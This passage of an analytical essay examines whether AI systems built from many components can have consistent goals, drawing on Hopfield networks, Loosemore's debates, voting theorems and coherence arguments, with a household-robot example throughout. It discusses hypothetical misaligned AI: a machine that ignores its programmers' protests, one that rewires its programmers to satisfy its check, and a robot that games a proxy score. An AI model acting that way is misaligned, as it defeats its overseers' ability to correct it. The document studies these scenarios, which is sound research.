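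The policies in the auction also learn how much to bid, and the best bid depends on what the other policies are pursuing. This makes bids strategic, unlike Q-values, which are forecasts that a learner can check against the rewards it later receives. A policy can gain by exaggerating its bid unless a high bid carries a penalty.

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a design with four controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. Each controller proposes a movement with a priority, and an arbiter averages the movements, weighted by priority. Averaging can produce a movement worse than any of the proposals. If one controller proposes steering left around a table and another proposes steering right with equal priority, the average is straight ahead, into the table. Training may teach the controllers to avoid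 such clashes, since they share a command signal. Although the controllers make separate proposals, the design has a single estimate of how good the overall situation is.

### A common scale

In Q-decomposition, separate learners estimate the values of actions, and a single arbiter adds up those values and chooses what to do, so the design is partly distributed. The sum counts one point of tidying reward the same as one point of battery reward. The priorities are consistent because the designer has put every need on a common scale. General theorems on combining preferences address what happens when there is no common scale.

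An error in the scale of the rewards can do as much damage as a wrong goal. If the designer makes the tidying rewards ten times larger, route B is worth 6 + 60 = 66, and route A is worth 100 because the robot now always tidies in the room. The robot takes A every time and never charges. Adding up values therefore limits the influence of a badly specified need only if its rewards are not too large. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* transforms the separate tasks so that their values still add up but a lower priority cannot outweigh a higher one. This protects the battery but brings back the kind of fixed ranking that Brooks's layers had.

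An engineer can find such an error by reading each learner's values for the two routes. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses a separate Q-function for each component of the reward, to make an agent's choices easier to explain.

Removing a learner is harder. Suppose the robot has always tidied in the room, so the battery learner, using Sarsa, values route A at 0 and route B at 6. If the engineer deletes the tidying learner, the robot takes B and gets 6, although it could now take A, charge, and get 10. It will discover this only by trying A again. A battery learner that used Q-learning would have valued A at 10 all along, because Q-learning calculates values as if the battery learner chose every later action, which is true once the tidying learner is gone.

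## Goals as the settled state of many weak constraints

Loosemore wanted to do without the arbiter that Q-decomposition still needs. The goals of his proposed machine depend on the state that a very large number of small elements settle into.

Loosemore contrasted this machine with a "Canonical Logical AI", the design he thought was assumed in most predictions of disaster. A logical AI stores its knowledge as statements with degrees of truth and derives new statements by fixed rules. Every element in its core stands for something identifiable in the world, and none has inner workings that could make a combination of elements behave unpredictably. Its goals are also statements, and it acts to maximise a utility function.

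He named his alternative "Swarm Relaxation". A single element may mean nothing, so "toy" might correspond to a pattern across thousands of elements. Each element changes its state to fit the weak constraints that connect it to others as well as it can. A weak constraint is a small influence between two elements that favours some combinations of their states, and other influences can outweigh it. Motivation works this way too, so the machine doesn't need to calculate utilities, and any it did calculate would not play a central part in what it did next.

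Under the logical plan, the household robot tidies because a stored statement specifies that the floor should be clear. Under Loosemore's plan, thousands of facts would each push the robot slightly towards tidying or away from it, including the toys on the floor, a visitor due at six and a child asleep on the sofa.

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), a longer version of the argument, Loosemore places the two designs at opposite ends of a continuum. Engineers who build logical systems add sanity checks, which compare a conclusion with other things the system knows. As these checks become more sophisticated, they take up more of the program, and a swarm relaxation system reaches its conclusions entirely through such checks.

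### How a network settles

In the debate that followed, Loosemore pointed to an early model of how people recognise printed words. It has units for the strokes in letters, for whole letters and for words, and these units excite or inhibit one another. If a smudge makes the last letter of WORK look equally like a K and an R, the unit for WORK becomes active and adds support to K. No word unit supports R, so the network settles on K without following a procedure for looking words up.

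Loosemore kept most of his own design private, but a standard model, which the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982, shows how settling works. Each unit *i* has a state sᵢ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The link wᵢⱼ between two units is positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict, and it has the same strength in both directions. Each unit also has a bias bᵢ, which is its tendency to be on regardless of the others. Its net input is

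hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + bᵢ

The units update one at a time. A unit switches on if its net input is positive, and off otherwise. The network's energy measures how badly its present state fits the constraints:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ bᵢsᵢ

The first sum runs over each pair of units once, and the second over every unit. Switching unit *i* on changes the energy E by −hᵢ, so a unit switches on only when this lowers E, and switching a unit off never raises E. Since the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing.

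Suppose the household robot has a charging unit with a bias of 1 and a tidying unit with a bias of 0.5. The link between them is −2, because the robot can't do both at once. A third unit, "person asleep", has a link of −1 to tidying, and the robot's sensors turn it on or off.

| Charging | Tidying | Energy, person awake | Energy, person asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | −1 | −1 |
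| off | on | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| on | on | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the robot is already tidying and everyone is awake, the charging unit's net input is 1 − 2 = −1, so it stays off. The tidying unit's net input is 0.5, so it stays on. The network remains at an energy of −0.5, although charging instead of tidying would lower it to −1. Switching one unit at a time would first raise the energy, which the update rule doesn't allow.

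Then someone falls asleep on the sofa. The tidying unit's net input drops to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it switches off. With nothing opposing it, the charging unit switches on and the robot drives to the dock. The designer never wrote a rule about charging while people sleep; the robot charges because the sleeping person changed the balance between tidying and charging.

When the person wakes up, the robot doesn't go back to the toys, because charging now holds the tidying unit's net input at 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. It stays on the dock until the battery is full enough for the charging bias to fall to zero. Similarly, a robot that is tidying won't leave for the dock until the charging bias rises above 2. The link works like MicroPsi's selection threshold and has the same risk. If the charging bias reaches only 1.5 even when the battery is flat, the robot will keep tidying until it runs out of power.

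If a designer weakens the link to between −0.5 and −1, the network settles on charging from every starting state. If the link is weaker than −0.5, both units stay on and the robot tries to go to two places at once. With a link of −2 and both units initially off, the unit that updates first turns on and keeps the other off. If they update simultaneously, they keep switching on and off together and never settle.

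Modellers sometimes add randomness to free a network from a poor state. In a Boltzmann machine, a unit switches on with probability

P(on) = 1/(1 + e^(−h/T))

where T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. At T = 0.5 with everyone awake, the robot's network would spend about 64% of its time on charging, 24% on tidying, 9% on neither and 3% on both. It no longer gets stuck, but it sometimes leaves the dock for no reason. Lowering the temperature gradually makes the network more likely to end up in its lowest-energy state.

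Energy resembles a utility function with the sign reversed. One of Loosemore's critics on an AGI mailing list argued that every system of urges and constraints has an equivalent utility function, namely their weighted sum. Hopfield's network does have such a sum, −E. But E ranks states of the network, whereas a utility function ranks outcomes in the world, and the robot stuck on tidying isn't maximising −E. The critic's stronger objection was that a machine that improves itself needs some way to judge its overall performance, which Loosemore's design seemed to lack. Adding one might create the single point of failure that Loosemore wanted to avoid.

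### No single point of failure

In Loosemore's 2011 account, outside signals fix the states of some elements, such as those connected to the eye, and other elements settle around these anchors. The "person asleep" unit is one such anchor. The motivation system provides more anchors, spread across many elements, which push the machine towards plans that fit its motives. A bizarre new motive would violate many constraints at once, so the system would settle back towards what Loosemore called "a large global attractor", a stable condition that it reaches from many starting points.

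The household robot's treatment of a child's drawing shows why having many constraints might help. Suppose a drawing is on the floor, and the unit for throwing it out has a bias of 1 because it looks like waste paper. In one design, a single rule protects drawings through a link of −2 to that unit. The net input is −1, so the robot keeps the drawing. If a programming error deletes the rule, the net input becomes 1 and the robot throws the drawing out.

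In the other design, 100 separate facts protect the drawing, such as that it has crayon on it, that a child was holding it this morning, and that someone has written a name in the corner. Each fact has a link of −0.02. The net input is again −1, but now the robot throws out the drawing only if at least 51 of the links fail. If each link has an independent 10% chance of failing, the probability of that is less than one in a trillion trillion.

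Loosemore thought that the vaguer an explicit goal was, the more dangerous it became. A machine can follow "put the red pyramid on top of the green block" without much interpretation. But if "improve thyself" is at the top of its goal stack, its behaviour depends on how it interprets a phrase that could mean almost anything. In a network of weak constraints, self-improvement could be only a tendency, as it is in most people, who try to improve themselves without obsessing over it.

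He did not claim that human motivation is safe, since people have selfish and aggressive modules as well as empathic ones. He proposed leaving out the selfish and aggressive ones, but this fits the rest of his account less well than he allowed. If the modules are separate enough to remove, damage to the empathic ones could also matter a great deal. If their constraints are thoroughly intertwined, removing aggression may change how everything else settles. The attractor argument also implies that any established motive, good or bad, would resist change, just as the robot's small network stayed stable while the battery ran down.

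### Errors that arrive together

The trillion-trillion figure depends on the links failing independently. If glare from the window has a 1% chance of hiding the crayon, the name and everything else about the drawing, then however many links the designer adds, the chance of losing the drawing is at least 1%.

A reader of the 2015 essay understood Loosemore to mean that a concept would go wrong only if many constraints went wrong together. That would be unlikely if the constraints' errors were unrelated, but the reader had little confidence that they were.

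A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose N constraints each have an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their sum is Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error, as a multiple of σ.

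| Correlation between errors | 100 constraints | 10,000 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

If the constraints' errors are unrelated, going from 100 constraints to 10,000 makes their average ten times more accurate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the same increase makes almost no difference, and 10,000 constraints are only about as good as ten independent ones.

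The calculation simplifies a real network, which does more than take an average. Settling can correct an isolated error, because the neighbours outweigh it, but it can also spread an error that many neighbours share. Shared errors seem likely in a machine that learns. The household robot would acquire all its constraints through one camera, in one house, from the same few people. If the family threw away every drawing during the month in which the robot learned about paper, thousands of its constraints would share the same bias.

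Loosemore agreed that the objection had identified the exact point of disagreement. He answered that the constraints in such systems are small and extremely independent, so an extremely inconsistent belief would be unlikely to survive. He also claimed that different minds built from large clusters of weak constraints would tend to arrive at the same concepts. For example, a machine would recognise psychological manipulation as a kind of force without a special rule, because manipulation involves deliberate deception, deception is connected with harm, and harm is connected with unfriendliness. This is plausible for one concept, but it gives no reason to expect independent errors, because constraints can be separate parts of a network and still be wrong for the same reason.

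Another critic doubted that a machine would have to make errors to do harm. He imagined one that weighs every constraint and still decides to sterilise people or rewrite the minds of ethical minorities. Some intelligent people have reached such conclusions too. Loosemore asked how thousands of constraints could all fail independently at the same time. The critic replied that none had failed, because the machine had counted the constraints against sterilisation but found that others outweighed them.

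Loosemore then compared the process to vision, in which a thousand clues settle into an interpretation that nearly all of them support. The critic answered that friendliness has no such minimum, because people disagree about what is good. The comparison with vision is weak because a smudged letter was written as either a K or an R, whereas two parents may disagree about whether to keep every drawing or clear the floor. The robot's network will still settle on a result, but the result's low energy will show only that it fits the network's own constraints.

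Loosemore accepted that nobody could prove a weak-constraint system safe. He wrote that such a system might be far more reliable than anything with a mathematical guarantee, but that its designers could offer only general remarks about how large collections behave. Hopfield's proof, for example, establishes that a network will settle, but not that it will settle into a good state.

In 2005 he had been more dismissive, comparing a proof about an AGI's behaviour to a proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson replied that this implied only that AGIs open to formal proof would resemble software more than organisms. He thought such AGIs would also use computers more efficiently, since computers are designed to run formal software.

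### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore also made an argument that does not depend on swarm relaxation working. It concerns machines such as the "Maverick Nanny", an AI whose programmers tell it to maximise human pleasure. It therefore plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and carries on when the programmers protest that this is not what they meant.

Loosemore argued that such a machine contradicts itself. If it is superintelligent, it knows that many of its concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to cut its searches short, so it knows that its reasoning can fail. Its programmers' horror also gives it strong evidence that its reasoning has failed this time. Yet it acts as if its conclusion were beyond question. Loosemore called this assumption of certainty the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought that a machine built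 on it would have ignored evidence throughout its development and so would never have become superintelligent.

He expected a logical AI to notice the contradiction, redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system, and store the code that checks its plans against its designers' intentions as securely as possible. In the 2015 version, the result of this check is always final. But a check that cannot be overruled is hardly a weak constraint, and an error in it could do as much damage as an error in a goal statement.

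Yudkowsky had also considered such checks and thought them an extremely good idea, but warned that they could go wrong. An AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it easier to rewire their brains than to improve the code. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. He concluded that Yudkowsky had put efficiency above every other directive, which no designer has to do.

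Both men have a point, because they describe different checks. If the check is a quantity to maximise, such as the programmers' satisfaction, the machine can score highly by rewiring the programmers, even without an extra directive about efficiency. If the check is a condition on every action, including rewiring, Loosemore's objection holds, but the programmers still have to define "consult" well enough that the machine can't meet the condition by asking a misleading question.

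### Knowing what people want

Critics of the infallibility argument replied that a machine can understand an intention without adopting it as a goal. In the discussion printed with Loosemore's essay, one reader imagines programmers who write a formula, B001, to represent benevolence. The AI may realise that B001 differs from what people mean by benevolence, but its program maximises B001, so it has no reason to switch.

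Suppose the household robot's tidiness score is the area of bare floor that its camera can see. The robot may know both that throwing out the drawing will raise its score and that the family wants to keep the drawing. These beliefs are consistent. The robot throws out the drawing without assuming its own infallibility, because the score doesn't depend on what the family wants. This seems to defeat the infallibility argument as a general claim about logical machines. A contradiction arises only if the robot's goal is to do what the family wants and it believes that they want the bare floor.

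Loosemore answered that the reader had merely restated the position the essay attacked. He argued that the scenarios are supposed to show that an AI could go wrong even if its designers did their best. Such designers would include a check on their own intentions, so it would be cheating to assume they had left it out. He regarded an AI built without any attempt at empathy as no more interesting than a bridge built from materials that can't hold a person's weight. Another critic replied that the scenarios were only illustrations, and that designers who guarded against each known failure could still miss others.

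A similar exchange had taken place in 2005, when Brian Atkins argued that understanding its own motives would not make an AI want to change them. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would have no step in its program where it decides to override that goal. Loosemore replied that under stress he sometimes shouted at his son, and afterwards wished he could switch off his anger permanently. He claimed that this wish came purely from self-knowledge, not from any additional motive. But he presumably regretted shouting because he loved his son. A father who understood his anger equally well but did not care about his son might not have wanted to change it.

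Loosemore then imagined an AI whose only motive is curiosity and which can choose what to enjoy next. He thought it would be "slightly inclined" to choose compassion, because other motives might lead it to wipe out all sentient beings, which are rare and fragile. Again, the choice makes sense only if the AI already prefers a universe with sentient beings in it.

### Goals walled off from knowledge

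Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the machine is built. Loosemore's critics imagined a goal system separate from the machine's knowledge, so that the machine could learn what people mean by happiness while the definition in its goals stayed the same. Loosemore imagined a machine without that separation. One participant in the debate observed that each side drew sensible conclusions from its own assumption and thought the assumption too obvious to state.

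One of Loosemore's defenders argued that walling off an AI's goals from the rest of the system is unnatural and takes extra work. He compared it to designing a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button on the dashboard, which engineers could do but have no reason to. An opponent considered the wall good engineering, because a clearly specified utility function in its own module is the most direct way to make an AI do what its designers want. In the opponent's view, letting the goals evolve with everything else would only make the machine harder to predict.

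Removing the wall doesn't guarantee that knowledge will affect motives in the right way. A third participant pointed out that a goal system connected to the machine's knowledge still has to attach the right meanings to its terms. For example, the robot's network could contain a unit for "the child will be upset" that comes on at the right times. If its link to throwing out drawings is 0 and no indirect path connects them, the robot will know that the child will be upset and bin the drawing anyway. A positive link would be worse, because expecting the child to be upset would make the robot more likely to bin the drawing. The same mechanism handles knowledge and motivation in this network, but the strengths of the links determine how one affects the other.

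Loosemore could reply that a rich network would not have such isolated links, since being upset is connected with harm, harm with unkindness, and so on. That may be true of a network that has learned from people, but the learning has to produce those connections with the right signs and strengths, and it has to do so early. Critics pointed out that designers must choose an AI's first goals before it is clever enough to understand what they mean, and that a later, wiser version can't correct them. Loosemore proposed raising the machine from infancy, keeping its motives in step with its growing knowledge and watching for deviations. This answer is more promising than the infallibility argument, but it makes safety depend on people noticing a deviation in time.

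Loosemore wrote in 2015 that swarm relaxation AGIs "have not been built yet", and that there was little or no research on using the method for a whole AGI. But he believed that human minds work this way, so he counted seven billion working examples, against none for logical AI. If he is right about human minds, they are evidence that constraint relaxation can produce general intelligence. They are not evidence that engineers can build a safe version, because by his own account people aren't safe, and nobody has tested how people would behave without their aggressive modules.

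Outsiders also could not test Loosemore's design. He said he had kept it largely private because the mechanisms that made its motivation safer would also make the AGI extremely powerful. Today's large language models are neural networks, but they compute each word in a fixed series of steps instead of settling into a low-energy state, so they are only indirect evidence about his proposal.

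## Whether many components can yield one consistent goal

Hopfield's network always settles because each change lowers its energy. Other ways of combining components have no quantity that every change lowers, and some of them never settle.

Imagine that the household robot chooses its errands by majority vote among three drives, which rank the errands like this:

| Drive | First | Second | Third |
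|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | charge | tidy | answer |
| Tidying | tidy | answer | charge |
| Social | answer | charge | tidy |

Charging beats tidying by two votes to one, because the battery and social drives both rank it higher. Tidying beats answering, and answering beats charging, also by two votes to one. Each drive has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Someone with cyclic preferences can lose money by acting on them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, they trade it for C, trade C for B, and then pay a small sum to trade B for A, which leaves them with A again and less money.

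The robot can lose out in this way without anyone exploiting it. While it is tidying, a majority of its drives favours going to the dock. At the dock, a majority favours the kitchen, and on the way to the kitchen, a majority favours the toys. If each change of course uses 1% of the battery, and two drives always favour the change despite that loss, a robot that starts at 20% will run out of power after 20 changes without finishing an errand.

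A designer could stop this by holding only two votes and keeping the final winner, but then the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between charging and tidying, charging wins and then loses to answering. If the first vote is between tidying and answering, the final winner is charging. If the first vote is between answering and charging, the final winner is tidying.

Cycles are uncommon in a case this small. Of the 216 ways three drives can rank three errands, only 12 produce a cycle. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. Suppose a rule turns every possible combination of rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options using only how the voters rank those two. Such a rule must have a dictator, a voter whose preferences always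 win.

### Three judges and a contradiction

Majority voting can also produce contradictory beliefs. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) gives the example of three judges in a breach-of-contract case. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if he took a certain action and had a contractual obligation not to take it.

| | Took the action | Had an obligation not to | Liable |
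|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, also called the doctrinal paradox, every judge is consistent, but the court as a whole accepts both conditions for liability and still finds the defendant not liable.

The household robot could have the same problem if its components voted on whether the oven might be on, whether the person in the kitchen couldn't check it, and whether to go to the kitchen. The robot should go only if the first two are true, but its components could accept both and still vote to stay with the toys. An engineer who read the first two results would then predict the wrong action.

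List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat the dilemma as one case of a general impossibility theorem that they had proved two years earlier. The theorem concerns voting rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It gives every individual equal weight.
- It decides each proposition only from the individual judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

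No such rule always produces a complete and consistent set of collective judgments, as the case of the three judges shows. Since the rule treats the judges equally, only the number of votes matters. "He took the action", "he had an obligation not to" and "he is not liable" each have two votes, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the court has to conclude that he did not take the action, had no obligation not to take it and is liable, which is also a contradiction.

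A group can avoid inconsistency by treating some propositions differently from others. The court could vote only on the two conditions and derive the verdict from them, which would make the defendant liable, or vote only on the verdict, which would make him not liable. List proves that majority voting also gives consistent results if the judges can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the court then adopts the middle judge's opinions. The three judges in the example cannot be arranged this way, and a designer has no guarantee that a robot's drives can be.

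List and Pettit conclude that a group needs some procedure beyond voting on each proposition separately to be a consistent agent. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, they argued in a 2011 book that real groups facing the dilemma respond as an agent would, by keeping the group rational. A group can do this without one member making every decision. For example, the robot's components could vote on the facts, and a simple rule could derive the errand from the results. But the designer, or some part of the robot, would have to choose which propositions the components vote on.

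### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Rankings and yes-or-no votes leave out how much is at stake for each component. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members have utilities as well as rankings. It has three main conditions:

- Each member's preferences between gambles fit the expected-utility rule.
- The group's preferences fit it too, using the same probabilities.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

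Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities (apart from a constant, which makes no difference to any choice):

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, none of the weights has to be negative.

A coin toss helps explain why the formula is a sum. Suppose one plan gives the battery component a utility of 10 and the tidying component 0, and another does the reverse. Tossing a coin between them gives each component an expected utility of 5. A third plan gives each component exactly 5. Both components are indifferent between the coin toss and the third plan, so the robot must be indifferent too. Its utility for (5, 5) must therefore be halfway between its utilities for (10, 0) and (0, 10). A formula that gave extra credit for equal shares would make the robot prefer the third plan. Applying the same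 reasoning to every possible gamble leaves only weighted sums.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group already has consistent preferences, so it doesn't show that separate components will form a unified group. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the same formula from a different assumption. In the paper's setup, two players who share the same beliefs about the world jointly build a machine. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both of them.

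His proof is geometric. He plots each policy as a point, with one player's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The machine can choose between any two policies at random, so every point on the line between them is also available, and the available points form a convex region. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper-right edge of this region. A straight line can touch the region at that point without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the weights. The argument depends on the machine being able to randomise at the start and then keep to the policy it picked.

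Neither result determines the weights. Q-decomposition, for example, gives every learner's reward a weight of one. Critch points out that serving one player and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal. The household robot could therefore have consistent goals and still put no weight on answering people.

### Components with different beliefs

Fixed weights are no longer enough when the components expect different things to happen. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

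If the robot splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each of them now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below a third, Bob always gets the cake, and if it is above two thirds, Alice always gets it. In between, the robot always splits it.

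Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must judge each player's interests by that player's own beliefs, and must multiply each player's starting weight by the probability that player assigned to what the machine later observes. For example, if Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights change to 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob. In effect, Alice and Bob have bet control of the machine on the cake's color, and each expected to win.

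The same process can change the household robot's priorities a great deal. Suppose its battery and tidying components start with equal weights but have separate models of the house. Each day, the battery component assigns a probability of 80% to what the robot observes, and the tidying component assigns it 60%. After ten days, the ratio of their weights is (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1. The battery component now has about 95% of the weight because it makes better predictions, which is no evidence that charging matters more than tidying. In this form of goal drift, every part works correctly, but the designer's rule for changing the weights produces priorities the designer didn't choose.

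Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and warns that they may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs and utilities. A designer could keep the weights from shifting by giving every component the same model of the world, since equal predictions leave the weights unchanged. That would make the robot less distributed, and an error in the shared model would affect every component.

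### Two ways to pool probabilities

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes the subagent favours. A subagent's utility for an outcome *o* is log Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability it gives to *o*. The paper uses this measure because developers train most neural networks to maximise the log-probability of the training data.

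There are two standard ways to combine the subagents' distributions:

Linear pool: P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o)

Logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

The weights βᵢ add up to 1, and Z is a constant that makes the final probabilities add up to 1. Linear pooling averages the subagents' probabilities, which has the same effect as choosing a subagent at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, so an outcome stays unlikely if even one subagent gives it a probability close to zero. Logarithmic pooling is closely related to Harsanyi's formula because it takes a weighted sum of the log-utilities and converts it back into probabilities.

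Suppose two equally weighted components in the household robot both favour a compromise, tidying the toys near the dock and then charging.

| | Battery component | Tidying component | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only charge | 19% | 1% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Only tidy | 1% | 19% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Compromise | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90.2% |
| Average utility for each component | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.81 | −0.51 |

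The first two columns give each component's average utility when the robot follows that component's own distribution. Linear pooling makes both components worse off, because each one's worst outcome now happens a tenth of the time. Logarithmic pooling makes both slightly better off, because the compromise becomes more likely.

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every subagent, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. If the robot can only charge or tidy, two components with different distributions have no compromise outcome to favour. Even with more outcomes, some groups have no set of positive weights that benefits everyone. If each of the robot's two components gave the compromise a 70% probability and its own favourite errand 29%, equal weights would leave both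 worse off.

These gains depend on comparing the pool with a component that acts at random according to its own probabilities. If the battery component always chose the compromise when acting alone, its utility would be log 0.8, or −0.22, and no pool could improve on that. Lee and colleagues also analyse only single steps, so their theorems do not show that the combined agent will pursue the same goal at later steps.

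### The pressure argument

A designer can therefore build a unified agent out of many parts, for example by adding up the components' utilities. Omohundro and Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a capable system will tend to become unified whether or not its designers intended it.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript of a 2008 conference talk on what he called the basic AI drives. He argued that a system whose choices do not fit a utility function has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for no benefit, and that a system that can improve itself has a reason to remove them. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), claiming that a family of mathematical theorems supports expected utility.

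This argument fits the robot with the voting cycle well, since the robot wastes 3% of its battery on each lap and all three drives would do better if it finished any errand. A robot that could notice the waste and rewrite its own voting rule would probably do so. But ending the cycle does not necessarily give the robot a utility function.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this objection. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the pressure argument in three steps:

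1. There are theorems proving that an agent will be liable to choose dominated strategies unless its choices fit the expected-utility rule. (A dominated strategy is worse than an alternative in some way the agent cares about, and better in none.)
2. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Their choices will therefore fit the expected-utility rule.

Thornley objects to step 1. He checked the theorems that people usually cite for it and found that none proves it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility rule if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it does not involve dominated strategies. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes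 completeness. The "Dutch book" arguments restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

### Gaps in a ranking

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can violate completeness even though the agent always has to choose something. An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and adding a small bonus to one option shows which. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it contains an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

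Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it exploitable. Suppose an agent has the egg and could trade it for the album, then trade the album for the same egg with a scratch on it. It has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so it might make both trades and end up with a scratched egg when it could have kept a perfect one.

But nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has given up the perfect egg would therefore keep the album. He argues that this policy protects the agent from every trap of this kind without requiring it to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), that it knows which trades are coming, and that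 it can plan ahead.

The policy also requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down. A fully distributed robot might have no single part that keeps this record. Its charging component could turn down an option on Monday, and its tidying component could then accept a worse version of that option on Tuesday.

A critic replied to Thornley with a short theorem. If an agent can put a price on every switch between situations, and nobody can profit by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is less than the pressure argument needs. The critic found Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem odd, but agreed that completeness was open to doubt. The pressure argument therefore applies to the voting robot but not, by itself, to a robot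 with gaps in its preferences.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Several components can produce gaps in a system's preferences without producing cycles. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. It never pays for a series of trades that returns it to the topping it started with, but no utility function over toppings describes its behaviour.

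Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can reproduce any set of preferences without cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. Each member ranks the options, and the committee prefers B to A only when B is at least as high in every member's ranking and higher in at least one. He also argues that financial markets behave like such committees. A market's choices depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, so two markets with different histories can choose differently at the same prices.

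This kind of consistency can be useless to the household robot. Giving each of the three drives a veto would end the voting cycle, but every change of errand has one drive against it, so the robot would never switch. If it started with the toys, the tidying drive would veto every trip to the dock, and the robot would keep tidying until its battery died. Its choices would still fit a consistent set of preferences, and nobody could exploit it.

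Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable these committees are. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, two people called David and John share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
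| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and somebody offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. With both vetoes, they reject every offer, and their average utilities are 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If they give up these vetoes, they accept every offer, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

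Such an agreement does not always benefit both people. If three quarters of the offers were to change anchovy to pepperoni, David would lose so much anchovy that his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the agreement partly random. If David keeps his veto with a probability of two thirds, they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni in place of some of the mushroom, and each gains 0.25 on average.

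The committee can make a deal like this whenever its members all prefer one option to another but share no preference between either of those and a third. Wentworth and Lorell argue that once the members have made every such deal, the committee's preferences fit a utility function. A committee that doesn't make these deals misses out on gains, so it has a reason to make them even if nobody can exploit it.

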